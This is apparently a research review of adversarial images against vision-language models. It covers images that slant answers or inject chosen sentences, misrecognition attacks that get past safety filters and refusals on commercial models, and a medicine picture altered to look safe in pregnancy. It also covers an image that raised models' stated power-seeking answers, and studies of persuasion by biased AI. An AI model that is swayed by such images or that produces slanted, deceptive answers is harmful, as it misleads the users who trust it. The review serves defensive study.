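Lan and colleagues tested pictures on LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (11 billion) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion). They used 10,000 training steps and a budget of 16/255, half of Zhang and colleagues' default.

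Each of the six tasks used one picture. For the city, pizza and portrait pictures, the wanted answers were critical. The other three pictures each combined two opposing scenes, and the wanted answers favoured technology over nature, war over peace, or power over humility. Each picture had 105 to 210 training pairs and 30 to 55 new test questions.

Two tests measured the slant. In the multiple-choice test, the model had to choose between the wanted answer and its opposite. In the open-ended test, the model wrote its own answer, which GPT-4o scored from 1 (the opposite opinion) to 5 (the wanted opinion, in detail).

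The comparisons were a clean picture, a clean picture with a system prompt (text that an application's operator places before the conversation), and an image made by Bailey and colleagues' method, probably prompt matching. The system prompt that Lan and colleagues list for the city tells the model to be negative or critical and focus on the landscape's flaws. Each cell gives the multiple-choice rate, then the open-ended score.

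| Model | Task | Clean picture | System prompt | Bailey and colleagues' image | Phi image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | City | 18.5%, 1.06 | 31.5%, 1.02 | 59.3%, 1.74 | 74.1%, 4.00 |
| | Pizza | 11.8%, 1.47 | 41.5%, 1.86 | 44.1%, 3.41 | 50.0%, 4.09 |
| | Portrait | 0.0%, 1.06 | 33.3%, 1.04 | 46.7%, 2.72 | 60.0%, 4.13 |
| | Technology | 38.6%, 1.56 | 59.1%, 1.73 | 68.2%, 2.80 | 77.3%, 4.11 |
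| | War | 27.3%, 1.13 | 38.2%, 1.36 | 45.5%, 1.31 | 67.3%, 3.15 |
| | Power | 42.2%, 1.67 | 57.8%, 1.80 | 53.3%, 2.48 | 64.4%, 3.07 |
| Llama-3.2 | City | 1.9%, 1.00 | 50.0%, 1.48 | 5.6%, 1.19 | 100.0%, 3.77 |
| | Pizza | 5.9%, 1.56 | 82.4%, 3.82 | 50.0%, 2.65 | 88.2%, 4.32 |
| | Portrait | 10.0%, 1.23 | 83.3%, 1.86 | 33.3%, 2.07 | 50.0%, 3.13 |
| | Technology | 27.3%, 1.58 | 63.6%, 1.93 | 40.9%, 1.48 | 90.9%, 3.68 |
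| | War | 14.6%, 1.02 | 72.7%, 1.16 | 38.2%, 1.04 | 78.2%, 3.17 |
| | Power | 37.8%, 1.67 | 64.4%, 2.64 | 57.8%, 1.02 | 75.6%, 2.71 |

LLaVA-1.5 chose the critical answer to 10 of the 54 questions when shown the clean city photograph and to 40 when shown the altered version. The system prompt did better than Phi in only one of the 12 multiple-choice comparisons (the portrait on Llama-3.2) and in none of the open-ended ones.

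The open-ended scores matter more, because users rarely give a chatbot two finished opinions to choose from. The two measures can also give conflicting results. With the system prompt that favoured war, Llama-3.2 chose the pro-war answer 72.7% of the time, but its open-ended answers scored only 1.16. A rate near 50% is hard to interpret, since a model that chose at random would get the same result. LLaVA-1.5's 50.0% for the pizza could mean that the image made it choose at random, but its open-ended score of 4.09 suggests a real change of opinion.

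Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three, was also vulnerable. It chose the critical answer about the city 66.7% of the time, up from 3.7%, and the critical answer about the portrait 100.0% of the time, up from 10.0%. It still chose peace and nature most of the time, but it chose war more often (40.0%, up from 5.5%) and technology more often (43.2%, up from 13.6%). Its open-ended scores for war and technology were 3.58 and 3.41, compared with 1.02 and 1.41 for the clean pictures.

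These effects are large, but each comes from a single picture, and the portrait had only 30 test questions. The changes between Zhang and colleagues' two versions suggest that a different city photograph might give a quite different rate.

GPT-4o's scoring instructions also give blatant slant higher scores. An answer that is negative but too brief gets a 4, while a more detailed one that softens its criticism or mentions a minor good point gets a 3. A balanced answer gets a 2. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion might well prefer the answer that scores 3. Some of the high scores may therefore come from answers that users would find odd, like the obscene description of the city.

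For the city photograph on LLaVA-1.5, a larger budget raised the open-ended score up to 16/255 but made little difference beyond that. The score was 1.85 at 4/255, 2.22 at 8/255, 4.00 at 16/255 and 4.07 at 32/255. Lan and colleagues call 16/255 effective and stealthy, but they didn't test whether people notice the change.

### Changing how a model describes itself

Lan and colleagues also made images that change the personality a model expresses. The test questions don't refer to the picture, and most come from a set Anthropic built to evaluate whether models express risky goals, such as a desire for wealth or power. On 200 test questions, LLaVA-1.5 chose the power-seeking answer 56.0% of the time without an attack and 97.5% with the altered image. Llama-3.2's rate rose from 43.5% to 89.0%.

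When asked about possibly becoming the world's first superintelligence, LLaVA-1.5 normally replied that it had no opinions. With the altered image, it replied confidently that it could "achieve such greatness". The test measures only what the model writes about itself, not whether it would act differently if it had a chance to gain power.

A third set of questions tested whether the image makes the model state falsehoods. Lan and colleagues write that Phi kept higher open-ended scores than the other methods on these questions, but on Llama-3.2 Phi scored 4.14, lower than the 4.52 scored by the image from Bailey and colleagues' method.

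### A patch or border for any picture

Lan and colleagues trained one pattern on 50 or 60 pictures of landscapes, food or people, to avoid computing a separate perturbation for every picture. They tested the pattern on the same number of new pictures.

Faint noise is a poor choice for this purpose because part of the pattern can be lost. Adding noise to a nearly white pixel can push its value above the maximum of 255, and the software then cuts it to 255. Lan and colleagues instead replaced part of the picture with a patch or surrounded the picture with a border, so the pattern's pixels are the same every time.

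The table gives the results for critical answers, in the same format as before.

| Model | Pictures | Clean | System prompt | Patch | Border |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Landscapes | 28.3%, 1.10 | 46.7%, 1.08 | 45.0%, 4.18 | 53.3%, 4.25 |
| | Food | 34.0%, 1.32 | 46.0%, 1.36 | 48.0%, 3.36 | 58.0%, 3.72 |
| | People | 18.0%, 1.04 | 50.0%, 1.14 | 42.0%, 4.26 | 58.0%, 3.62 |
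| Llama-3.2 | Landscapes | 23.0%, 1.40 | 100.0%, 3.55 | 100.0%, 3.95 | 100.0%, 4.15 |
| | Food | 12.0%, 1.02 | 100.0%, 4.74 | 96.0%, 4.12 | 100.0%, 4.55 |
| | People | 22.0%, 1.18 | 96.0%, 1.48 | 68.0%, 2.23 | 72.0%, 2.56 |

The open-ended scores rose in every case, so the slant carries over to new pictures. On Llama-3.2, the system prompt scored higher than both patterns on food and produced more critical choices about people.

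These patterns are easy to see. LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels. The default patch is 168 pixels wide and covers a quarter of that area, and the default border covers 44%.

Smaller patterns can also work. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder divides the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A border 14 pixels thick fills the outer ring of squares, about 16% of the total, and scored 3.45 on landscapes. A 10-pixel border doesn't fill any square and scored 2.55. A patch of 56 by 56 pixels covers 16 squares, less than 3% of the picture, and scored 3.90, but one of 28 by 28 pixels had no effect.

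Lan and colleagues also split an 84-by-84-pixel patch into 36 small squares and spread them across the picture. This scored 3.62, and they consider it much harder to notice. A thin border seems more practical, because users might mistake it for a decorative frame.

### Are meta-instructions limited to fixed behaviour?

Lan et al. argue that the methods of Bailey et al. and Zhang et al. are easy to detect because they "only generate fixed content or behaviors". They add that the target model's alignment and ability to follow instructions limit what these methods can do.

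The first criticism is mostly wrong about meta-instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained on a different answer to each question, and nearly all the models' answers were relevant. Only the spam and link images add the same text every time. If "fixed behaviour" means only that each image carries one slant chosen in advance, the description also applies to Phi.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, made images that cause a model to give a fixed reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." They did this by increasing the model's attention to the image while it writes its reply and reducing its attention to the question. A slanting image can't work this way, because the model must still answer the question. On InternVL-2.5, another open VLM, the target reply appeared for 95.7% of questions unrelated to the picture.

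Zhang and colleagues give the claim about instruction-following some support in their introduction, where they describe their method as "limited only by the model's ability to follow instructions". But their results contradict this, since some of their images, such as those that made LLaVA answer in Spanish, worked much better than the equivalent written instructions.

The argument is stronger against prompt matching, which copies the model's response to a written prompt, but the evidence is mixed. On LLaVA-1.5, images made with Bailey and colleagues' method beat the system prompt in five of the six multiple-choice tasks, which shouldn't happen if the images could only be as effective as that prompt. On Llama-3.2, they did worse than the system prompt in all six. However, the images may have copied different prompts from the ones they were compared with.

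Part of the criticism does apply to meta-instructions in a different form, because ChatGPT's safety training may restrict which slanted answers it will write. Lan and colleagues avoid this limit by using an unaligned model, but Zhang and colleagues' method would also work with answers from such a model.

Lan and colleagues also argue that hidden instructions work much less well when the user's question is unrelated to them. Neither group tested this well. Zhang and colleagues asked only about the picture. Lan and colleagues used personality images to change answers to questions that didn't mention the picture, but they had trained each image on the same kind of question.

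Neither group tested the other's method, and their results are not comparable because they used different models, pictures, budgets and scoring. Phi's strong results for critical answers suggest that the preference loss may help, since Zhang and colleagues' negative images mostly failed. But Phi also used more training answers, five times as many steps and questions that invite an opinion. Lan and colleagues varied the budget and the sizes of the patch and border, but not the objective. The obvious experiment is to train two images on the same pictures and target answers, one with cross-entropy and one with the preference loss.

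### Slant later in the conversation

Lan and colleagues tested only single questions. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes an attack on longer conversations, in which the picture stays in the model's context after the user changes the subject. The attacker wants the model to behave normally until the user asks about a chosen topic, then give the attacker's recommendation. The four recommendations concern a stock, a political vote, a car and a phone.

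The training uses at least two kinds of example. In one, the user asks for a caption or a landmark's name, and the image should not change the model's normal answer. In another, the user asks about the target topic. In the tests, the model writes all its earlier replies from scratch, so the attack has to work in a conversation that the attacker didn't write. The success rate excludes cases where the model gives the target answer throughout.

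This resembles model spinning, with the topic as the trigger, but it uses a picture instead of altered weights. The budget is only 8/255, at which Phi had little effect on opinions about the city. But the tasks differ, and recommending one particular product is probably easier than slanting answers to many questions about a picture.

An attacker can also train an image on the model's internal state instead of its answers. Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer:

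hₗ′ = hₗ + α·v

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. One way to find v is to compare activations for contrasting examples of a behaviour. Steering with v requires access to the model whenever it runs. *VISOR* (2025) instead finds an image that produces similar activations across many prompts, so whoever supplies the image no longer needs that access. *VISOR++* (2025) optimises a single image for several models at once. Unlike a meta-instruction, the image is a general control signal, and its content doesn't have to matter to the user.

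### Coloured words and better lighting

Some visible changes also shift a model's judgement. In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), an image-generation model repeatedly edits a picture, such as a product photograph, changing its lighting, background or composition to make VLMs choose it over other pictures more often. The optimised edits significantly changed the choices of frontier models. Sellers have long used good lighting to attract human buyers, so it is hard to say when such an edit becomes an attack.

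In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested an even simpler change, the colour of words in an image. They made 100 short sentences containing both positive and negative words, such as one describing a new system as excellent but its design as terrible. They displayed each sentence in black on a white background, then coloured either its positive or its negative words. They used six colours at three intensities, which gave 36 coloured versions of each sentence, and asked four VLMs to label the sentiment of each version.

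Ide and colleagues score a positive label as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. A colour's bias is the average score of the sentences in that colour minus the average score of the black ones. For example, a bias of +0.42 could mean that 42 of the 100 sentences went from neutral to positive, or that 21 went from negative to positive.

| Model | Largest positive bias | Largest negative bias | Range, short sentences | Range, long sentences |
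| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Qwen2-VL became most positive when the positive words were green or blue, and most negative when the negative words were red. These were the largest effects among 36 colour conditions, so chance may have exaggerated them a little. But stronger colours tended to have larger effects on Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2, which suggests the bias is real.

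Colour barely affected the LLaVA models, but they also did very badly on questions about text in pictures. Their trouble reading such text may partly explain why colour had so little effect.

In the long sentences, the positive words were mostly in one half and the negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL's answers always matched the second half, regardless of colour. Ide and colleagues conclude that position matters more than colour in such texts, but IDEFICS2 doesn't fit this conclusion because its range increased.

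Anyone can colour words, since it requires no optimisation or access to a model. But the method only works on pictures that contain text, and it shifts general sentiment rather than support for a chosen party or product. Readers can also see the colours, although they look like ordinary formatting.

It is unclear why colour has this effect. Ide and colleagues found that in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, a word's colour affects how positive or negative its image is. Green words were relatively positive, as expected. Blue words were relatively negative, even though blue made Qwen2-VL more positive, so CLIP's associations can explain only part of the result.

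## Do the images work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

Making a slanting image requires the model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish for their main models. To slant answers from those models, an attacker has to make the image on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one.

### Images made on MiniGPT-4

Zhang and colleagues made sentiment images using the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 and tested them on four other open VLMs and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each cell gives the clean rate, then the rate for the transferred image.

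| Target model | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 15% → 32% | 12% → 43% | 73% → 86% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2 7B) | 26% → 44% | 5% → 35% | 69% → 86% |
| LLaVA (Llama-2 13B) | 13% → 47% | 3% → 12% | 84% → 59% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 13B) | 11% → 31% | 26% → 42% | 63% → 88% |
| GPT-4o | 28% → 23% | 5% → 6% | 67% → 83% |

On the open models, the images raised the share of positive answers by 17 to 34 percentage points and the share of negative answers by 9 to 31. On GPT-4o, the share of positive answers fell slightly and the share of negative answers barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may preprocess images in some unknown way or use a different type of encoder. Their average success rates for the transfer test (39%, 33% and 80%) exclude GPT-4o. Including it lowers the positive and negative averages to 35% and 28%.

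The neutral images raised the share of neutral answers from GPT-4o by 16 points, but this may have little to do with the meta-instruction. If noise in a picture makes GPT-4o's answers more reserved, neutral answers will rise and positive ones will fall whatever the attacker intended. Random noise of the same size would be a good control.

The way Zhang and colleagues chose the images also inflates the figures. They took ten versions of each image from different points in the optimisation, tried all ten on the target model, and kept the one with the highest success rate, but they did not select the clean picture this way.

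Suppose an image has no effect, and the target model gives positive answers 15% of the time. On 60 questions, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.15 · 0.85 / 60), or 4.6 points. The best of ten independent versions will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 22%. This 7-point inflation is smaller if the ten versions produce similar answers. Most of the gains on open models are well above 7 points, so they are probably real, but LLaVA's rise from 3% to 12% negative answers is much less certain.

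Choosing the best version also requires access to the target model. An attacker who knows which model the victim uses can query it to find the best version, although a fair test would then measure success on new questions. An attacker who doesn't know the model can't do this, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack can work without that knowledge.

Some transferred images did better than images made for the target. InstructBLIP gave negative answers 18% of the time with its own negative images and 42% of the time with those from MiniGPT-4. This gap is too large to be explained only by luck in choosing among ten versions. One possible reason is that the later steps of the optimisation fit the 40 training questions too closely, so an earlier version works better on new questions. If so, the main results for InstructBLIP understate what the attack can do.

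The transfer test covers only sentiment, so it provides no evidence that images with a Republican or Democratic slant work on any model other than the one used to make them, even another version of MiniGPT-4.

### Why hidden instructions transfer poorly

Other researchers have had less success with transfer, even among open models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreak images on more than 40 VLMs. Every image worked on the model they had optimised it for, but almost none worked on any other, even if the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once didn't help either.

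An image made on one model transferred only partially, and only to near-copies of that model. When two VLMs had started from identical weights and one was trained on some extra data, the image raised the second model's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked. An image made after one pass through the training data had little effect on the same model after three passes. Transfer was strong only when the image was made using eight close relatives of the target together, and outsiders have no such relatives of GPT or Claude.

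These results seem at odds with the gains Zhang and colleagues found on open models, but changing an answer's sentiment is easier than jailbreaking a model. A few favourable words can change the sentiment label, while a jailbroken model has to write a detailed harmful answer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on a simple mathematical model. Let φ(x) be a network's internal representation of an input x, and let the network's output be w · φ(x), where w is a fixed vector. A second network computes the same function, but with its internal coordinates rotated. Any change to the input changes both outputs equally. Adding the same vector δ directly to each network's representation does not, because the same numbers represent a different direction in the second network.

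If the rotation is random and δ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second network is R times as large, where R is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. With H dimensions, the average size of R is about

√( 2 / (πH) )

For H = 4,096, this is 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

This account seems to predict that altered images will transfer between VLMs, because an image is an input. Gupta and colleagues argue that a VLM's language model treats only text as its true input, and that an image acts more like a change to the language model's internal representation. The projector that fits image features to the language model (the matrix W in LLaVA) differs from one VLM to the next. Gupta and colleagues compared several VLMs' representations of the same pictures just after the projector and found no two VLMs with similar representations.

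They also tested soft prompts directly. Those that jailbroke one language model mostly failed on unrelated models, but often worked on differently fine-tuned versions of the same Llama 3 model, whose internal representations were very similar. The attack transferred between VLMs when they skipped the projector and optimised an image's vectors for the language model alone, but a real attacker can't do this because they can supply only pictures.

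The explanation should also apply to meta-instructions, because they work as soft prompts delivered through pixels. But Gupta and colleagues tested jailbreaks rather than slanted answers, and they acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

### Making a model recognise the wrong thing

A different kind of altered image does work on commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), a separate group at ETH Zurich, altered pictures so that models would recognise something other than what people see. They call this authority laundering, because users mistake the attacker's falsehood for the honest judgement of an assistant they trust.

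They computed the changes on public versions of CLIP by moving a picture's vector towards that of another picture or a short phrase. Most pictures had a perturbation budget of 8/255, a quarter of the default for meta-instruction images. The table gives their results for news photographs and for people. The Gemini row shows results from Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the news photographs and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the people.

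| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

**News.** The first column covers eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the September 11 attacks. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered each one to bring it closer to the phrase "fake news", then asked every model five times whether the photograph was authentic.

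Some of the "fake" verdicts behind these rates may be responses to visible noise in the altered pictures and not to the hidden phrase. In a separate test, the researchers showed some of the models an original and an altered picture together, and the models could identify the altered one by its noise. Perturbing the same photographs towards an unrelated target would show how many of the verdicts were due to noise.

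**People.** The other two columns cover ten public figures. Each person's photograph was altered to resemble each of the other nine. Hiding a person's identity was much easier than making the model name a particular other person. This test excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people in pictures.

But that refusal was not reliable. The researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about an actor's death to resemble a photograph of Elon Musk. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified him as Musk in every attempt, although the article named the actor. When the article was about a drug arrest, GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to name anyone, while Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk all five times.

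**Products and advice.** In the product test, all six models recommended a $440 Casio watch over a $50 one. After the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to resemble a Rolex, all six recommended the cheaper watch. The researchers also altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models described it as safe during pregnancy in every attempt. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave a warning.

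The product and medicine results come from single, hand-picked pictures, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often. The remaining case studies concern safety filters. Image generators refused requests to edit the original pictures but accepted 70% to 100% of the same requests for the altered versions.

The attack has practical weaknesses. Models can often read text in a picture, so the medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255. Long answers can also expose the deception. Grok's detailed answer about an altered picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, included the name Roaccutane, which an attentive user would notice. In the test with public figures, almost no attack produced the chosen name at a budget of 4/255.

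### Why misrecognition transfers better

Authority laundering and meta-instructions both change V(x), the image encoder's output, in the VLM formula y = D( T(p) ⊕ V(x) ). Authority laundering makes V(x) resemble the output for a different picture, so the language model D answers as it normally would, but about the wrong picture. A meta-instruction is meant to make D write a slanted answer about the original picture.

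Asking a model what the picture shows will usually reveal the difference. LLaVA still described the apple as red under both political meta-instructions. One given the altered watch picture should describe something like a Rolex.

According to Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, misrecognition transfers better because it targets basic visual representations that different models share. As evidence, they optimised an image of random noise to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The resulting image contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with fragments of the words. The optimisation had partly produced a picture of the target, which other models trained on similar pictures can recognise.

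A positive spin has no particular appearance that an image could reproduce, so an image that causes one probably relies on how a specific language model responds to the vectors from its own projector. Gupta and colleagues found that this part differs most between models.

However, nobody has compared the two attacks under equal conditions. The laundering images were optimised against several encoders and under small random edits, which helps them transfer, while Zhang and colleagues optimised their meta-instruction images against a single model. More effort might help slanting images transfer, but Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks failed even when optimised against eight models, which suggests that this would not be easy.

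### What a perfect illusion could achieve

To find the limits of authority laundering, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues imagine an attacker, which they call a perception oracle, with complete control over what the model perceives. The attacker picks one picture for people to see and another for the model, and sometimes also writes the question. The model then answers honestly about the picture it was shown. If this attacker can't get a particular answer, no real attack of this kind can.

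Even the perfect attacker can't make a model with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" when a user asks who died today, because no picture would make that answer honest. But an attacker who controls the question can get around this by showing people a headline about a billionaire's death, showing the model a photograph of Musk, and asking "who is it?". The model names Musk without claiming that he is dead, and readers wrongly conclude that he is.

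The same limit rules out many slanted answers. One is LLaVA's description of a falling stock chart as an opportunity for investors. A laundering attack could make the model describe a rising line instead, but the user would see that the chart shows a fall. To put a favourable spin on the real fall, the attacker has to change how the model interprets the chart. Meta-instructions can do this in principle, since they don't depend on an accurate answer about a different picture, but they have not yet worked on a commercial model.

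Both attacks can influence some judgements. An image that makes a model mistake a cheap watch for a Rolex produces a favourable recommendation, which is enough for a dishonest seller. The "fake news" pictures also come close to slanting answers, because they aim to change how the model judges the photograph rather than which object it sees. It is unclear whether this would work for other judgements, such as support for a political party.

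### Chosen sentences from commercial models

Hidden images can also make commercial models output specific text. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to make models output a chosen sentence in two tasks, each with 100 pictures and a budget of 16/255. In the picture description task, the target was a recommendation, such as to search for a certain website. In the science question task, it was "None of the above".

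| Model | Picture descriptions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

An output counts as a success if another language model rates its similarity to the target above 0.3, a low threshold. For picture descriptions on GPT-4o, the average similarity was only 0.339, so many of the successes must have been loose matches. For the science questions, the average was 0.820, about the same as the success rate, which suggests that nearly all of those successes closely matched the target sentence.

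This shows that attacks that control a model's words do not always transfer poorly. But making a model produce a fixed sentence is simpler than slanting many different answers, and Ding and colleagues did not test slants.

### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have tested images that slant answers on any model released in the second half of 2026. The only commercial model in Zhang and colleagues' transfer test was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

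Recent work on commercial models mostly concerns misrecognition. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) reports altered images that changed how GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a scene. In one example, the models' descriptions of a buckle shifted towards a cat in a bathroom.

The studies closest to slant, including Ide and colleagues' work on coloured words, used open models. *VISTA* (July 2026) describes an attempt to give three open VLMs a negative stance towards chosen subjects by fine-tuning each on 100 negative question-answer pairs per subject. This method is closer to model spinning than to a meta-instruction.

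A basic test on a current commercial model would be cheap. Zhang and colleagues have released scripts that make the images, and a test as large as their main one would take 900 queries per slant. It would also need clean pictures and pictures with random noise for comparison. If the images failed, that would show only that slants made on a 2023 model don't transfer. Images made on a newer open model might do better.

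## Could slanted answers serve propaganda?

Zhang and colleagues list propaganda among the likely uses of slanting images. They suggest that search engines, news summarisers and personal assistants could produce it when they process untrusted pictures. For this to work, five things have to happen:

1. **Someone posts the altered image where people will find it.** This is easy.
2. **The alteration survives the website's processing.** Many sites compress the pictures that users upload. On MiniGPT-4, JPEG compression cut the rate of positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to the clean rate of 18%.
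3. **A user gives the image to a susceptible model and asks about it.** The images slanted answers from several open models but not from GPT-4o. How often people ask a chatbot about pictures they find online is a separate question, which Zhang and colleagues do not address.
4. **The model gives a slanted answer that fits the question.** This is the best-measured step. On the open models, success ranged from almost never to nearly half the time, depending on the slant.
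5. **The answer changes the reader's view.** Zhang and colleagues leave this to future user studies. Experiments with other kinds of slanted AI text give a rough idea of what to expect.

Every step has to work for the propaganda to succeed. If an image doesn't change GPT-4o's answers, it can't persuade GPT-4o's users, however convincing a slanted answer would have been.

### Slant without falsehood

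Propaganda does not have to be false. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) uses a textbook definition of propaganda as the "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to suit the propagandist. This is broader than the "biased speech" that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov meant by propaganda-as-a-service, but neither definition mentions truth. Jose and colleagues point out that propaganda is harder to detect than false claims, which fact-checkers can compare with known facts, because it often selects true facts and relies on emotional language.

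They study six common techniques: name-calling, loaded language, casting doubt, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. Name-calling includes flattering labels as well as hostile ones. One slanted answer about Zhang and colleagues' photograph of armed men calls the men freedom fighters, and the other calls them terrorists. Both are name-calling, and a user can't check either label by looking at the picture. The slanted answers about the stock chart use minimisation and appeals to fear.

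The diagram from Zhang and colleagues' own paper illustrates a different use. They write that their experience with conference reviews generated by language models motivated the example. An author who expects reviewers to consult a chatbot could alter a figure so that answers about it are favourable. Only a few people would ask about the figure, but each could affect whether the conference accepts the paper. Still, the demonstration gives limited cause for worry. LLaVA already praised the paper without any hidden instruction, so the positive spin made little difference. The negative spin had more effect, but authors have no reason to put it in their own papers, and a rival normally can't replace a figure in someone else's submission.

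A relevant but slanted answer might persuade people more than an obvious falsehood, which readers can check and which gives them a reason to distrust the source. A slanted answer may contain nothing false, and it comes from an assistant that the user chose to consult. This applies only if the slant is subtle. Blatant slants, such as LLaVA's partisan answers about the apple, would probably make people suspicious of the assistant, even if they didn't suspect the picture.

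### Experiments on slanted AI text

Several experiments have found that people's opinions move towards the side a biased writing assistant argues for. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant argued in favour of social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

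Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. Few people noticed the bias. Even when the assistant contradicted their own opinion, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments with over 2,500 people on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

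People in these experiments were writing their own arguments, while someone who asks about a picture only reads the answer. This difference probably matters, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the suggestions had less influence when people read them as static text.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested a situation closer to reading a chatbot's answer. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries shifted attitudes in the intended direction (d = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms).

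The harm summaries also shifted people's support for related policies (d = 0.23), but the benefit summaries barely did (d = 0.04). This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it would hinder an attacker, because Zhang and colleagues' images made answers more positive much more reliably than more negative.

Users also ask chatbots follow-up questions, which a search summary doesn't allow. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) let 299 Democrats and Republicans question GPT-3.5 about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage. Without telling the participants, they had instructed some versions of the model to favour the liberal or the conservative side. Most people used the model like a search engine, and 81% of first questions asked what the topic was. The biased versions significantly shifted opinions in their own direction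 in five of eight comparisons with a neutral version.

Participants then divided a city budget among four services with the model's advice. Democrats who consulted the conservative model on average cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. But participants had to send the model at least three messages in each task, and the researchers had written instructions to keep the bias consistent. An altered image that works less than half the time would give many users a mixture of slanted and ordinary answers.

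### Models that try to persuade

Effects are larger when the model's task is to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, moving opinions 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale. So the message moved opinions by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41), and the conversation by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

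The most successful of eight persuasion strategies was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A short answer about a photograph has room for only a few claims, so the 7-point effect of a written message is a better guide to the effect of a slanted answer than the 10-point effect of a conversation. Even 7 points is probably too high, because the message was written to persuade.

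Other studies found that reading a message can be enough to change opinions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that such messages changed readers' views across three experiments with 4,829 people, including on polarised issues such as an assault weapons ban. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, messages about four policies moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Jose and colleagues cite an experiment in which 43.5% of people who read propaganda written by GPT-3 agreed with its main claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group.

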